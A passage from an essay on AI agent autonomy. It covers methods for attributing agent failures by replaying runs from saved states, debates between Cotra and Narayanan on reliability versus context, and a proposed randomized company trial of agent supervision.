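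The most effective remedy Sah and colleagues tested was to give every request an identifying key and make every server ignore repeats, which only some servers had done before. Recovery by the commercial models rose from 33 to 97 percent, with no duplicate payments or other repeated effects. The agent's skill and knowledge stayed the same, yet a company could reasonably let it do more after such a change. An experiment on autonomy should therefore hold the surrounding systems constant or vary them deliberately.

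### Rerunning a failure from the middle

Researchers can test what caused an agent's failure by going back to the moment before the error and changing one thing, but they have mostly read transcripts instead. After reading 95 failed runs, Wang and colleagues judged that independent reviewers, task requirements fixed at the start, and rechecking beliefs against the environment would have addressed most of the errors. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that reading transcripts cannot distinguish a cause from something that merely happened alongside the failure. It proposes restoring a saved state and letting the same agent continue with a history that differs only in the suspected cause.

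Suppose the billing agent has altered last month's invoices. The engineer restores everything to just before the change, then lets the agent continue 20 times with its history unchanged and 20 times with one added line stating the rule about credit notes. If the agent gets the invoices right in 2 runs without the line and 18 with it, the missing rule caused the failure. If it gets them right in 15 runs either way, the original failure was mostly bad luck.

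The unchanged runs are essential because any rerun might succeed by chance. *ReplayRCA* (2026) uses a similar control. It replaces a single action in a failed run and compares the result with a "placebo", in which the original action stays in place and the agent continues afresh from there.

The same method can separate missing context from poor context handling. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) changes only what the model sees at one decision, and sorts the faults by whether information is missing, degraded, buried or polluted. The credit-note rule might be absent, garbled by a summary, lost in a 300-page handbook or contradicted by an outdated policy. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) makes a related distinction between insufficient context and a "context miss", where the agent had the information but didn't use it.

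Reruns need an environment that the researcher can restore. *ReplayRCA* first repeats every recorded action and continues only if each observation exactly matches the original. That works for a database or a code repository, but not for a customer who has already read an email.

### Cotra and Narayanan's tests

In their 2025 conversation, Cotra and Narayanan looked for observations that would change their minds. Cotra proposed an agent that could shop or plan a wedding reliably, but triple-checked everything and so was too slow and expensive to sell. Narayanan said this would be "super convincing", since he didn't expect cost to remain a barrier for long. At the time, he had seen nothing to suggest that more computing power alone would make agents reliable.

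This is a good test of the reliability explanation if the agent gets no new information. More checking wouldn't help an agent that booked the wrong venue because it didn't know that the couple's parents aren't on speaking terms. But checking "everything" could include asking the couple, so an experimenter should build two versions, one that may ask people questions and one that may only check its own work. Voting has since let a small model complete a million moves of Towers of Hanoi under the second condition, but that task is easier than planning a wedding because there is nothing to ask about.

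They also discussed whether training on games, code and simulations would carry over to messier work. Narayanan expected agents to learn how to handle unusual cases largely inside real organisations, and said that strong transfer from simulations would count against his view. It would also count against Patel's version of the context explanation, in which an agent needs months in a job. This is hard to test because, as Cotra pointed out, outsiders don't know what a model has trained on, so they can't tell whether it transferred a skill from other training or practised the task directly.

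Cotra's last proposal was to look inside AI companies for internal trials, logs and surveys showing AI systems quickly gaining the authority of team leads, handling procurement and moving large sums of money. Narayanan agreed that this would substantially change his views. If AI companies delegated this authority rapidly while others using the same models did not, that would suggest that something other than slips was limiting autonomy elsewhere.

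Narayanan thought no single yes-or-no forecast could settle such a dispute, and preferred to compare each worldview with a set of indicators. He also recommended uplift studies, which give some people a tool and withhold it from others. These studies measure how much an agent helps, but they can separate causes only if researchers also vary what the agent knows or how people supervise it.

### A trial inside a company

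A laboratory can show why agents fail, but it can't show why people hold them back. A company with many teams could find out by assigning changes to them at random:

- Some teams get briefing documents and an agent memory that keeps earlier corrections.
- Some get better automatic checks.
- Some get a new default, under which low-risk changes go live without approval.
- Some get the new default and a written promise that the company, not the individual approver, answers for errors that slip through.

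The rest carry on as before. Assigning whole teams makes sense because colleagues share documents and habits. The company would measure how often people intervene per task, how much of the agent's work they accept without redoing it, and what the errors cost. It needs all three measures because interventions also fall when people stop checking.

Losses are the hardest to measure because serious ones are rare. If one task in 1,000 goes badly wrong, the company would need about 23,500 tasks in each group to detect a doubling of that rate. A cheaper method is to have inspectors closely check a random sample of finished work without knowing which group it came from.

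*Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot* (GitHub, 2026) reports a real trial of one of these changes. GitHub's agents saved facts they noticed while working, along with the lines of code that supported them, and checked those lines before using a fact again. Developers merged 90 percent of the coding agent's pull requests (proposed code changes) with memory and 83 percent without, so the share they didn't merge fell by about two fifths.

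This is stronger evidence for the context explanation than the null results with context files, because real developers decided whether to accept the work. But most of the saved facts were already in the code, so memory probably improved how the agent handled context more than it supplied missing context. It may also have prevented slips, such as updating a version number in only two of three places. GitHub, which sells the agent, didn't report how many corrections the merged changes needed or whether developers supervised the agent less.

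### Results that would count against each explanation

There would be strong evidence against the reliability explanation if voting and good verifiers barely improved an agent's work, while a full brief made it good enough that people didn't need to intervene. In that case, teams in the company trial with better checks would intervene as much as before, while teams with briefing documents would intervene less.

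The opposite result would count against the context explanation, but only if the agent had taken in the brief, which the experimenters could check by quizzing it on the rules before it starts. If it answers correctly, breaks none of the rules, and still produces work that people reject at the old rate, then missing information wasn't the obstacle. Patel's claim about learning on the job would also be weaker if capable newcomers with the same documents did no better after six months than in their first week.

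Habit would explain the limit if people stopped intervening once the default changed, stuck with the change, and had no extra losses. This result would also be the most direct evidence of a deployment overhang. If losses rose, the old caution would have been justified, whatever its reason.

If accountability is what limits autonomy, teams should switch approvals back on soon after the default changes, even when they agree that the agent's work is good enough. They would leave approvals off only where the company had promised to answer for errors. Where the law requires a named person to approve something, they would keep approvals on despite that promise.
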